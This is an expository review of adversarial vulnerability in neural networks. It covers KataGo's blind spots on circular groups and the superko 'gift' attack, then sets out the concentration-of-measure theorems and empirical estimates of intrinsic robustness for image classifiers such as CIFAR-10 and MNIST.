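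The same two networks differ on *ladders*, a tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. The group escapes if it reaches friendly stones and is captured if it reaches the edge, so the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the group escapes. This output was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid, counting undecided answers as wrong. The team collected over 1.6 million ladders from human games of the kind the networks had trained on, so a lack of examples can't explain the convolutional network's difficulty. It seems to struggle generally with patterns that stretch across the board.

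KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the network released in 2026 as much stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results for circular groups, and improvement in ordinary fights is weak evidence about them. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

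### Too few rings, and too many kinds of them

Only the part of Wu's account about training data remains consistent with the transformer result. A network of any design can learn a simple rule that almost always works if the exceptions rarely affect its training. Wu estimates that large rings that are not otherwise safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. His figure is an expert's guess, but the effect of adding rings to KataGo's training supports it. After Wu began to start a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, the network's predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months and were still improving. If rings had already been that common, adding a few more should have made little difference.

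The result supports the claim that rings were rare. It is much weaker evidence for the counting mechanism, because a network with almost any fault would improve with training on the positions it gets wrong.

The later results are also hard to explain by rarity. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in which 18% of the victim's training games were against adversaries that built rings. That is well over a hundred times Wu's estimate of the natural rate, yet new ring attacks still beat the trained victim. Tseng and colleagues point out that the programs failed to learn a shape that amateurs pick up easily, despite training on many games that the shape decided.

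Wu's answer is that rings come in a huge number of kinds. The ring may be large or small and may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be in a capturing race with that group, with the stones outside, or with both. Each group's number of liberties can also vary. Self-play explores the equivalent variety in ordinary capturing races fairly well, but what the network learns there does not seem to carry over to rings. An adversary needs to find only one or two kinds that the victim gets wrong, and once it is winning, finding more brings no benefit.

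So the network sees too few examples of each kind of ring, which matters because it learns the kinds more or less separately. A person who understands that a ring can be captured like any other group can handle every kind. The counting hypothesis may explain this difference. A network could keep its faulty counting rule and learn exceptions for the rings it meets in training, which may be easier than replacing a rule that works well everywhere else.

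Rings may also be the extreme case of a wider weakness with large groups. Before it learned to exploit rings, Wang and colleagues' adversary beat a version of KataGo that used no search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. The adversary surrounded these groups with single stones in atari. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and lost both. With 4,096 visits of search, it almost always avoided this mistake.

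### A separate blind spot about repetition

The gift attack needs a different explanation because it involves only a recapture that the superko rule forbids, with no ring or long chain of stones.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed which version of the superko rule applied. He points out that similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves happen in a different order and superko plays no part, so the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless and does so even in the rare case where the rule reverses the result. The input that marks forbidden moves comes too late to help, because it marks the recapture only once the adversary has taken the two stones.

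The whole mistake happens within two or three moves, so a modest search usually finds it. In a ring attack, the capture can be many moves away, which is one reason search is a much poorer defence against it.

The two faults have different mechanisms, but in both the network relies on a regularity that holds in almost all of its training games, and the attacker arranges an exception. Wang and colleagues built a third exception by hand, a position in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any others. The plan is obvious to a human, but Black has to follow it for a long time without a mistake, and when KataGo plays itself from this position, Black loses 40% of the games.

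### Does self-play cause the problem?

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. In self-play, a program trains only against itself. If neither side tries to surround a large ring, the program never plays the games that would teach it to defend one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the program has little incentive to explore because its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way.

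Wang and colleagues cite two papers on the older, underlying question of whether strength in games is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play may fail to converge where strength is not transitive. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, which would confine the problem mostly to the early stages of training. A novice-level adversary that beats KataGo is an exception to this trend, but it need not refute it, since practically every other player of that level would lose to KataGo every time. The trend still offers little protection, because an attacker can train an adversary specifically to be an exception, as Wang and colleagues did.

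The fault can also arise without self-play. Ju and colleagues trained their networks only on human games, yet the convolutional one still lost most of its games from ring positions. Humans, like KataGo in self-play, rarely build large weak rings, so both kinds of training data contain few examples of them.

Another participant in the discussion with Wu argued that the two explanations are compatible. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in the top left corner. The adversary would then switch to the top right, and the network would learn to avoid rings there but forget about the top left. This cycle would repeat indefinitely. Part of this happened when Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against KataGo's first defence, and the ring moved from a corner to the middle of one side.

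The victims in the nine-round experiment mostly did not forget what they had learned, and usually kept beating all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a store of training games large enough to include every previous round. That prevented the circling, but new variants of the attack still succeeded, so the failure was one of generalisation. Self-play helps to explain why KataGo encountered so few rings before 2022, but not why training on many more of them afterwards did so little to prepare it for the next one.

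### The facts that a theory has to explain

A general theory of adversarial vulnerability that claims to cover Go has to account for at least the following:

1. Programs far stronger than any human are almost certain that a large ring of their stones is safe when a beginner could see that it is in danger.
2. Breaking the ring by changing one or two stones can remove the error, even when the change has almost no effect on the true state of the game.
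3. Independently trained programs share the error. So do a vision transformer and a small network trained only on human games, although a hybrid design reduces it.
4. Large weak rings are very rare in ordinary games, both between humans and in self-play.
5. Training on ring attacks protects a program against the kinds it has trained on, but new adversaries keep finding other kinds that humans regard as the same.
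6. Extra search soon defeats the gift attack and some ring attacks, but the most effective ring attacks still win many games against very large searches.
7. At least one successful attack, the gift, involves no ring and depends on a rule that hardly ever matters.
8. The attackers use only legal moves over a whole game, and the positions they reach can be very far from ordinary play.

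## Does high-dimensional geometry put an error near every input?

Most of the geometric theorems show that if a model is wrong on a small share of inputs, almost every other input lies close to one of those errors. These theorems depend only on the size of the error region and how the data are spread over the space, not on the model's design or training, so they apply to every learning method, provided their conditions hold.

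### Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any equator

A sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions is the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to 1. Each squared coordinate averages $1/n$, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. If we call any one direction north, a point's height above the equator is its coordinate in that direction. For large $n$, the height of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

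On a globe of radius 1, the band between heights −0.2 and 0.2 covers 20% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, the standard deviation of a random point's height is only 0.045, and the same band covers more than 99.99% of the surface. This holds for any equator, since the choice of north was arbitrary. Two random points are therefore almost always nearly at right angles, which puts them about $\sqrt{2}$ radii apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses this fact to build a classifier.

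Suppose we start with the southern half of the sphere and add every point within 0.2 of it. The enlarged region covers 60% of the surface on a globe and at least 99.997% in 500 dimensions. Paul Lévy showed that any other set covering half the sphere would grow at least as much if enlarged in the same way.

The *concentration function* measures this growth for any space with a distance and a probability distribution $\mu$. Write $A_b$ for the set $A$ together with all points within distance $b$ of it. Then

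$$\alpha(b) = \sup\{\,1 - \mu(A_b) \;:\; \mu(A) \ge 1/2\,\}$$

The concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered after a set containing at least half the space expands by $b$. Concentration of measure means that $\alpha(b)$ falls very quickly as $b$ grows. For the sphere, with distance measured along the surface, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives the bound $\alpha(b) \le \sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)b^2/2}$.

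### From a small error region to almost everything

An error region usually covers far less than half the space, so Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) expand it twice in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. If the region has probability $p$, the first expansion uses a distance $b_1$ large enough that $\alpha(b_1) < p$.

1. Expanding the error region by $b_1$ covers more than half the space. Suppose it did not. Then the points further than $b_1$ from every error would make up at least half the space, and expanding *those* points by $b_1$ would leave at most $\alpha(b_1)$ uncovered. That is less than $p$, so the error region could not fit entirely into the uncovered part. Some error would lie within $b_1$ of a point that is supposedly further than $b_1$ from every error, which is a contradiction.
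2. The enlarged region now covers more than half the space, so the concentration function applies to it directly. Expanding by a further $b_2$ leaves at most $\alpha(b_2)$ uncovered.

On the 500-dimensional sphere with an error rate of 0.1%, the first expansion takes a distance of about 0.16. Another 0.13 is enough to cover 99% of the sphere. So 99% of inputs are within 0.29 of an error, although random inputs are about 1.41 apart. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the total drops to 0.12.

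This argument overstates the distance somewhat. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, get a sharper result by asking which error region of a given size stays furthest from a typical point. The answer is a cap, the part of the sphere above some height. If the cap contains 0.1% of the area, it begins about 3.09 standard deviations above the equator, since 0.1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The average input is at the equator, so the mean distance to the cap is about $3.09/\sqrt{n}$ radii. Any other region of the same size is at least as close on average. For a general error rate $p$,

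$$\text{mean distance to an error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the number of standard deviations beyond which a share $p$ of the bell curve lies. The limit is approximate because the heights follow a bell curve exactly only as $n$ becomes infinite. An error rate of 0.1% gives at most about 0.14 radii in 500 dimensions and 0.056 in 3,072.

Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly. To double the distance, a model that errs on one input in a thousand would have to cut its error rate to about three in ten billion.

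Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. When the researchers searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the researchers found no errors with the same search.

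They then trained 60 networks of three designs and sizes on varying amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance from a typical input to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate, so better robustness required fewer errors.

But a model can do this task without any errors. Checking whether a point's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 always gives the right answer, and an attacker would have to move the point by at least 0.15 to change it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* builds another robust classifier for the same data from the distances between points. Gilmer and colleagues also found that a simple network, which decides using a weighted sum of squared coordinates, learned a perfect rule when it received new random points throughout training. When the same design was trained on only a million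 points, most of its 500 weights ended up outside the correct range. The effects of the wrong weights cancelled out on random inputs, so the network made no errors on 20 million of them, but an attacker could pick an input on which those effects added up to a wrong answer.

The sphere theorem links robustness to accuracy but does not establish a minimum error rate. Proving that robust classification of spheres is impossible would require a separate argument that learning always leaves some errors.

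### The same result when an attacker changes a few coordinates

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument from the sphere to any space with a rapidly falling concentration function. They pay special attention to *normal Lévy families*, sequences of spaces in which

$$\alpha_n(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 n b^2}$$

for two constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that do not depend on $n$. With distances scaled so that typical points are about one unit apart, a model with a fixed error rate has an error within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of almost every input. Spheres, Gaussian distributions, uniform cubes and the set of all orderings of $n$ objects are examples.

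*Product distributions* also qualify. Their coordinates are random and independent of one another, but may follow different distributions. The natural measure of change is the *Hamming distance*, the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. It suits inputs such as strings of symbols, whose coordinates either match or don't.

The bound for this case follows from the bounded-differences inequality, also called McDiarmid's inequality. If changing one coordinate never changes a function $f$ by more than 1, then $f$ rarely strays far from its mean $m$:

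$$\Pr[f \le m - t] \le e^{-2t^2/n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[f \ge m + t] \le e^{-2t^2/n}$$

Let $A$ be an error region with probability $p$, and let $f(x)$ be the smallest number of coordinates that an attacker must change to move $x$ into $A$. Changing one coordinate of $x$ changes $f(x)$ by at most 1, so the inequality applies.

**The mean distance is small.** Inside the error region $f = 0$, so $f$ falls short of its mean by the full amount $m$ with probability at least $p$. The left-hand inequality with $t = m$ gives $p \le e^{-2m^2/n}$, and therefore

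$$m \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{p}}$$

**Few inputs are much further away than the mean distance.** With $t = \sqrt{(n/2)\ln(1/q)}$, the right-hand inequality shows that $f \ge m + t$ with probability at most $q$.

Adding the two distances shows that all but a fraction $q$ of inputs lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{p}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{q}}\right)$$

coordinate changes of an error. The table takes an error rate of 0.1% and leaves out the 1% of inputs furthest from an error.

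| Coordinates | Changes that suffice | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 34% |
| 3,072 | 187 | 6.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,376 | 0.34% |

The number of changes rises more slowly than $n$, so a longer input needs a smaller proportion of its coordinates changed. For a short input the guarantee can be weak, because it may involve changing a third of the coordinates, which is hardly a small perturbation.

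The formula's upper bound is close to the best possible. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 fair coin flips and a model is wrong on the 0.1% of inputs with the most heads. To reach that region from all but 1% of inputs, an attacker must be able to change about 150 flips, and the formula's upper bound is 187.

The argument does require the coordinates to be independent. If all 3,072 were copies of a single coin flip, only two inputs would be possible, all heads and all tails. A model that was wrong only on all heads would have an error rate of 50%, yet an attacker starting from all tails would have to change every coordinate to reach the error. Real inputs fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

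Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the argument to attacks on the training data. They treat a training set of $m$ independently drawn examples as one input with $m$ coordinates, and an unwanted outcome of training as the error region. Suppose a deterministic learning procedure has a 1% chance of producing a bad model from 50,000 examples. Their theorem implies that an attacker who can see the whole training set could raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most about 680 examples, all with correctly labelled ones.

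Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) replaces independence with a condition on how far probability has to move. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs from one class. For any other distribution $\nu$, let $W(\nu,\mu)$ be the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move probability to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$. The condition is

$$W(\nu,\mu) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}$$

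where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. If $\nu$ is $\mu$ restricted to a set of probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. Take one such restriction to the errors, with probability $p$, and another to the points further than $\varepsilon$ from every error, with probability $q$. Turning the first distribution into the second moves everything by more than $\varepsilon$. Going by way of $\mu$ costs at most the sum of the two allowed distances, so

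$$\varepsilon \le \sigma\sqrt{2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{p}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{q}}\right)$$

This bound has the same form as the Hamming bound. A Gaussian class with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate meets the condition in any dimension. With 3,072 coordinates and the same error rates as in the table, the distance is $6.8\sigma$, while two random members of the class are about $78\sigma$ apart. Like the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, Dohmatob's result applies only if the classifier already makes some errors.

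### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether the same reasoning applies to a model that never makes a mistake depends on which of the three definitions of a successful attack a theorem uses. Let $f$ be the model, $c(x)$ the true label of an input $x$, and $x'$ the altered input.

- **Prediction change:** the model's answer changes, so $f(x') \ne f(x)$.
- **Error region:** the answer is wrong for the altered input, so $f(x') \ne c(x')$.
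- **Corrupted instance:** the answer differs from the original input's true label, so $f(x') \ne c(x)$.

They agree about faint noise on a photograph but can disagree in other cases.

| Case | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig with faint noise now gets the label "airliner" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect model classifies points by hemisphere, and an attacker moves one across the equator | Yes | No | Yes |
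| An attacker turns a picture of a pig into one of a cat, and the model still answers "pig" | No | Yes | No |
| The model was already wrong, and nothing changes | No | Yes | Yes |

The hemisphere model matters most for the theorems. Almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, so an attacker can change the model's answer for almost every point by moving it slightly. But the correct answer changes too, so the model is right both before and after the move. If a theorem's definition of a successful attack includes this case, the theorem shows that most points are near a boundary between two classes, which is not necessarily a fault in the model.

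Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition in their main results and adapt the proofs to the prediction-change definition in an appendix. Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack succeeds if the altered input receives a label other than that of its original class. Gilmer and colleagues use the error-region definition. Their attacker stays on the sphere where the input started, so the true label cannot change and the corrupted-instance definition gives the same result.

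*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* also uses this definition, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list the paper under prediction change. The choice of definition doesn't affect the paper's theorem, which treats inputs the model already gets wrong as a separate case. For every other input, $f(x) = c(x)$, so the two definitions coincide. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses prediction change and never refers to true labels.

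### Theorems that also cover perfect classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the images come from a *generative model*, a function $g$ that turns a latent vector into a picture. The latent vector is a list of $d$ independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. The function must also be smooth, so that a small change to the latent vector changes the picture only slightly. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by a distance $t$ moves the picture by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$.

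Any classifier of pictures then divides up the latent space too, since every latent vector produces a picture with some label. Gaussian distributions are concentrated in the same way as spheres, and if no class takes up more than half the space, most latent vectors are near a boundary between classes. Smoothness carries this over to the pictures. The probability that a change of size at most $\eta$ alters the answer is at least

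$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that a typical picture, treated as a vector, has length about $\sqrt{d}$. If $L = 1$, a change of size 2 is 20% of that length when $d = 100$ and 2% when $d = 10{,}000$. The relevant dimension is therefore the number of latent numbers, not the number of pixels.

The generative model could have produced the altered picture in this theorem, which rules out the objection that adversarial examples exist only because the attacker leaves the set of natural images. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that one change can fool two classifiers. If the two disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of pictures, the guaranteed probability of fooling both is only $2\delta$ lower than that of fooling one. This may explain why attacks on one network often work on another.

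Real networks are much more vulnerable than the bound requires. For CIFAR-10, using a generative model with 100 latent numbers, the bound implies that changes no larger than 10% of an image's length can alter the answer for at least a quarter of images. In experiments, changes of 0.02% were enough to do this to an ordinary network and 0.2% to an adversarially trained one. The theorem is consistent with these results, but it would allow a classifier about 50 times as robust as the better of the two networks, so most of the measured weakness needs another explanation.

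The result also applies to people, since it covers any way of assigning labels. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision withstands small changes, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generative model with very many latent dimensions, so the theorem's assumptions fail for them.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* needs no generative model. Shafahi and colleagues place images in the unit cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and assume that no part of the cube is too crowded. Specifically, the probability density of a class never exceeds $U$ times that of a uniform distribution. The classifier must also assign that class to no more than half of the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

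$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that this is a misprint and that the proof gives $\pi$.

The proof starts from the region where the classifier gives some other label, which fills at least half of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues convert Gaussian random numbers into uniform ones, one coordinate at a time. This shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.5, so concentration in the Gaussian space carries over to the cube. The points more than $\varepsilon$ from the starting region therefore have a total volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. The probability that an input from the class falls among those points is at most $U$ times that volume.

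With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee is 99.3%. Two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are typically about 22.6 apart, so the attacker has to move an input less than 5% of that distance. But a class with $U = 1$ is unusual because it fills the entire cube evenly. A classifier that labels only half the cube as that class is wrong about at least half the class's members before any attack. If two classes each fill a separate half of the cube, $U = 2$ and the guarantee is 98.6%, even for a perfect classifier.

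The guarantee disappears if the classes are more compact. Suppose that every pixel in one class is in the darker half of its range and every pixel in another is in the brighter half. Restricting each pixel to half its range doubles the density, so $U = 2^{3072}$. The theorem then guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ is about 26, which is larger than the typical distance between random points in the whole cube. A classifier that measures the average brightness of the image is robust in this case, because an attacker would have to make a change of about 13.9 to move a typical image across the threshold.

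The distance measure matters just as much. Under the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value, the cube theorem gives no useful guarantee when $U$ is 1 or more and the classifier may assign half the cube to the class. For example, if images are uniformly distributed and their true label depends only on whether the first pixel value is above 0.5, a classifier that checks this value is perfect. An attacker with this budget can change its answer only for the roughly 6% of images closest to the boundary. In straight-line distance, a change of 0.5 is enough for every image. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their results are weak for per-pixel budgets and explain that sets like this one leave little room to improve them.

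### Finding the errors, and meeting the conditions

An attacker who knows that an error lies nearby still has to find its direction. On the 500-dimensional sphere, an error region covering 0.1% of the area may be only 0.14 away, but a random step of that length typically moves the input 0.006 towards it. Random noise can therefore be harmless to a model that has an error near almost every input. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding a network's nearest error is intractable in general, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that computational difficulty could prevent attacks even where adversarial examples exist.

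For product distributions, however, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that attacks can find errors efficiently whenever the error rate shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. The running time of these attacks grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. In these spaces, a system therefore can't generally rely on its errors being hard to find. For most networks and real data, the evidence that attackers can find errors comes from experiments.

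The theorems also do not establish that real data meet their conditions. Applying them to photographs requires showing that the pixels are close enough to independent, that the classes are spread out enough, or that a suitable smooth generative model exists. High dimension alone guarantees none of these conditions, as the example of images with darker and brighter pixels shows. Higham (2023) argues in *Can We Rely on AI?* that a designer can escape an inevitability theorem only by making one of its assumptions false. He suggests, for example, estimating the number of dimensions in which the data vary, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels, and reducing it if necessary.

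## Do real data meet the conditions of the geometric theorems?

The geometric theorems require inputs to be spread widely, and photographs may not meet that condition. Most lists of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and the ones that look like a dog or a truck fill a tiny part of the space of possible lists. Since 2019, several groups have tried to measure how images are arranged in that space and to test whether the theorems apply to them.

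### Searching for an error region with few neighbours

If images are concentrated, nearly all of them lie within the attacker's budget of any region that contains, say, 5% of them. A single such region with few other images within that budget is enough to show that a given dataset is not concentrated at that budget. A classifier that was wrong only in that region would be robust.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such regions in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody can check every possible region, so they considered only those formed by removing a limited number of boxes from the space. Their program finds images that have many close neighbours, groups them into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. This keeps the errors away from dense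 clusters, where they would put many images within an attacker's reach at once. They proved that the best region of this kind approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contains 5.9% of test images, and 18.1% are either in it or can be moved into it with a per-pixel budget of 8/255. A classifier that was wrong only in that region would have a robust accuracy of 82%. The best robust classifier they compared it with was wrong on 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% of attacked ones. When they looked at a region closer to that classifier's error rate, containing 14.2% of images, 29% were in it or within reach, so concentration could account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with a per-pixel budget of 0.3, where attacks on the best classifier succeeded for 10.7% of images and the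 estimated minimum was 8.3%.

These minimums were too high because the search had missed better regions. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, such as the region containing the brightest 5% of images. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 changes an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so an attacker can push an image into this region only if it is already nearly bright enough. Prescott and colleagues looked for cuts like this, in directions along which images vary a lot but small pixel changes have little effect.

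They first tried both methods on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where the right answer is 26.0%. Half-spaces gave 26.4% and boxes 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, they found a half-space that contains 5.2% of images, and only 6.3% are inside it or can be moved into it by a perturbation of up to 8/255. That would allow a robust accuracy of 93.7%, while a classifier with a 5% error rate cannot exceed 95% even without an attacker. The estimate for MNIST fell to 1.8%, so the apparent match between theory and practice disappeared there too.

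Finding a region like this is strong evidence that concentration does not force vulnerability, since Prescott and colleagues measured the region on images they had not used in the search. It does not provide a usable classifier, because nobody knows how to learn the hypothetical classifier that gives the correct label everywhere outside the region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) shows that such a classifier also makes strange mistakes, using two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The error region with the fewest neighbours is at the far end of one cloud, where the examples are easiest to classify, while real classifiers mostly fail where the clouds overlap.

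Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to contain ambiguous images. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people had labelled each image, and scored an image's ambiguity as

$$1 - (\text{share choosing the official label}) + (\text{largest share choosing any other label})$$

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 1 if another label is equally popular. Images that robust classifiers get wrong average between 0.17 and 0.23, while the whole test set averages below 0.1. Among regions that average at least 0.17 and contain at least 8% of images, the best one found would allow a robust accuracy of about 82%. Without the 0.17 minimum, the figure was 90%. The best classifier at the time reached 66%.

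The true maximum may be higher than the 82% that Zhang and Evans describe as the most one can hope for, because their search, like the earlier ones, can miss better regions. The best public model has since reached 75%. Ambiguous images explain little of the remaining weakness directly. When Zhang and Evans let one robust classifier skip the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

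### Small regions, separate classes and an empty bound

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have a localized distribution, with at least $1-\delta$ of its probability in a region of volume at most $Ce^{-an}$. They call such distributions "concentrated", which is confusing because the theorems based on concentration of measure do not apply to them.

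The proof takes inputs from a ball of radius 1 and an attacker who can move them a straight-line distance $\varepsilon$.

1. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier labels "dog". A picture of a dog is safe only if every point within $\varepsilon$ of it is also in $A$. Call the set of these safe points $A^-$.
2. If attacks succeed on at most a share $\delta$ of all inputs, then at least one class has $1-\delta$ or more of its probability in its own safe set. Suppose that class is dogs.
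3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, implies that the volume of $A^-$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ times that of $A$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ times.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 3,072 dimensions, the safe set has less than $10^{-140}$ of the volume of $A$. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface, so a class that lies away from the surface must occupy a tiny part of the region.

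People classify photographs robustly, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized. But localization is a weak condition. Their proof assumes that all data are at least $\varepsilon$ inside the unit ball, which alone confines the data to $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the ball's volume. Localized classes may also overlap. If images of dogs and cats occupied the same tiny region, no classifier could tell them apart, even without an attacker.

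Pal and colleagues therefore define *strong localization*, which also requires that each class has very little probability within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' regions. A robust classifier then exists. It labels every point within $\varepsilon$ of the dog region "dog", does the same for every other class, and loses accuracy only where these enlarged regions overlap.

One of their examples has two classes on a sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that separates them at distance 0.1 makes no errors. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can fool it on a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, on almost none of the second. The theorem from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* still holds for this example, but it guarantees nothing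 for the first class, whose density has no upper limit.

The same thing happens to that paper's hypercube bound, $1 - Ue^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$, where $U$ is the peak density of a class. If most of a class fits into a volume of about $e^{-an}$, its density must reach about $e^{an}$ somewhere. Putting $U = e^{an}$ into the bound gives

$$1 - \frac{e^{\,an-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

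This is a large negative number until $\pi\varepsilon^2$ is close to $an$, so the theorem says nothing about attacks smaller than roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{an}{\pi}}$$

Two random points in the cube are typically $\sqrt{n/6}$ apart. So if $a$ is above $\pi/6$, or about 0.52, the bound is vacuous for any attack smaller than that distance. Raising the dimension doesn't help, because the attack size needed for a useful bound also grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

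### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated $a$ for collections of vegetable seed photographs, food photographs, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to the program that made them. They shrank each original image to several sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the subject. An earlier test in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* instead enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block, which adds dimensions but no detail.

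To estimate the volume of a class, the team drew the smallest box that contained all its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most. From 32×32 to 96×96 pixels, the average $a$ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the AI-generated pictures. The value of $a$ was above 0.52 for every class at every resolution. At $a = 2.91$, the hypercube bound is uninformative unless the attacker can move an image at least 96% of the length of the cube's longest diagonal.

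The rise in $a$ is less certain than its size. Fitting a box in $n$ dimensions takes more than $n$ images, and the seed collection has only 300 per class, so the team made about 100 altered copies of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device and don't treat the copies as a faithful sample of the class. At 96×96, an image has 27,648 dimensions, and each class had only slightly more images than that, counting the copies. A box fitted to so few images looks too thin in its narrowest directions, which would raise $a$ at high resolution even if nothing else changed. Much of the localization is also common to all the images. The whole seed collection reached an $a$ of 2.31 at 96×96, so the small volumes do not show that the classes are well separated, which the team considers impractical to test.

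In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks got easier as resolution rose, although they might be expected to get harder if localization made images easier to classify robustly. The team trained 192 networks, using four designs and four resolutions. Some networks had no defence, and others used adversarial training, image compression or noise removal. For each network, the team found how large a change was needed to fool it on 90% of the images it otherwise classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The typical change per pixel value is in steps of brightness out of 255, and the total distance is the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) calculated from the same results.

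| Images | Typical change, 64×64 | Typical change, 400×400 | Total distance, 64×64 | Total distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

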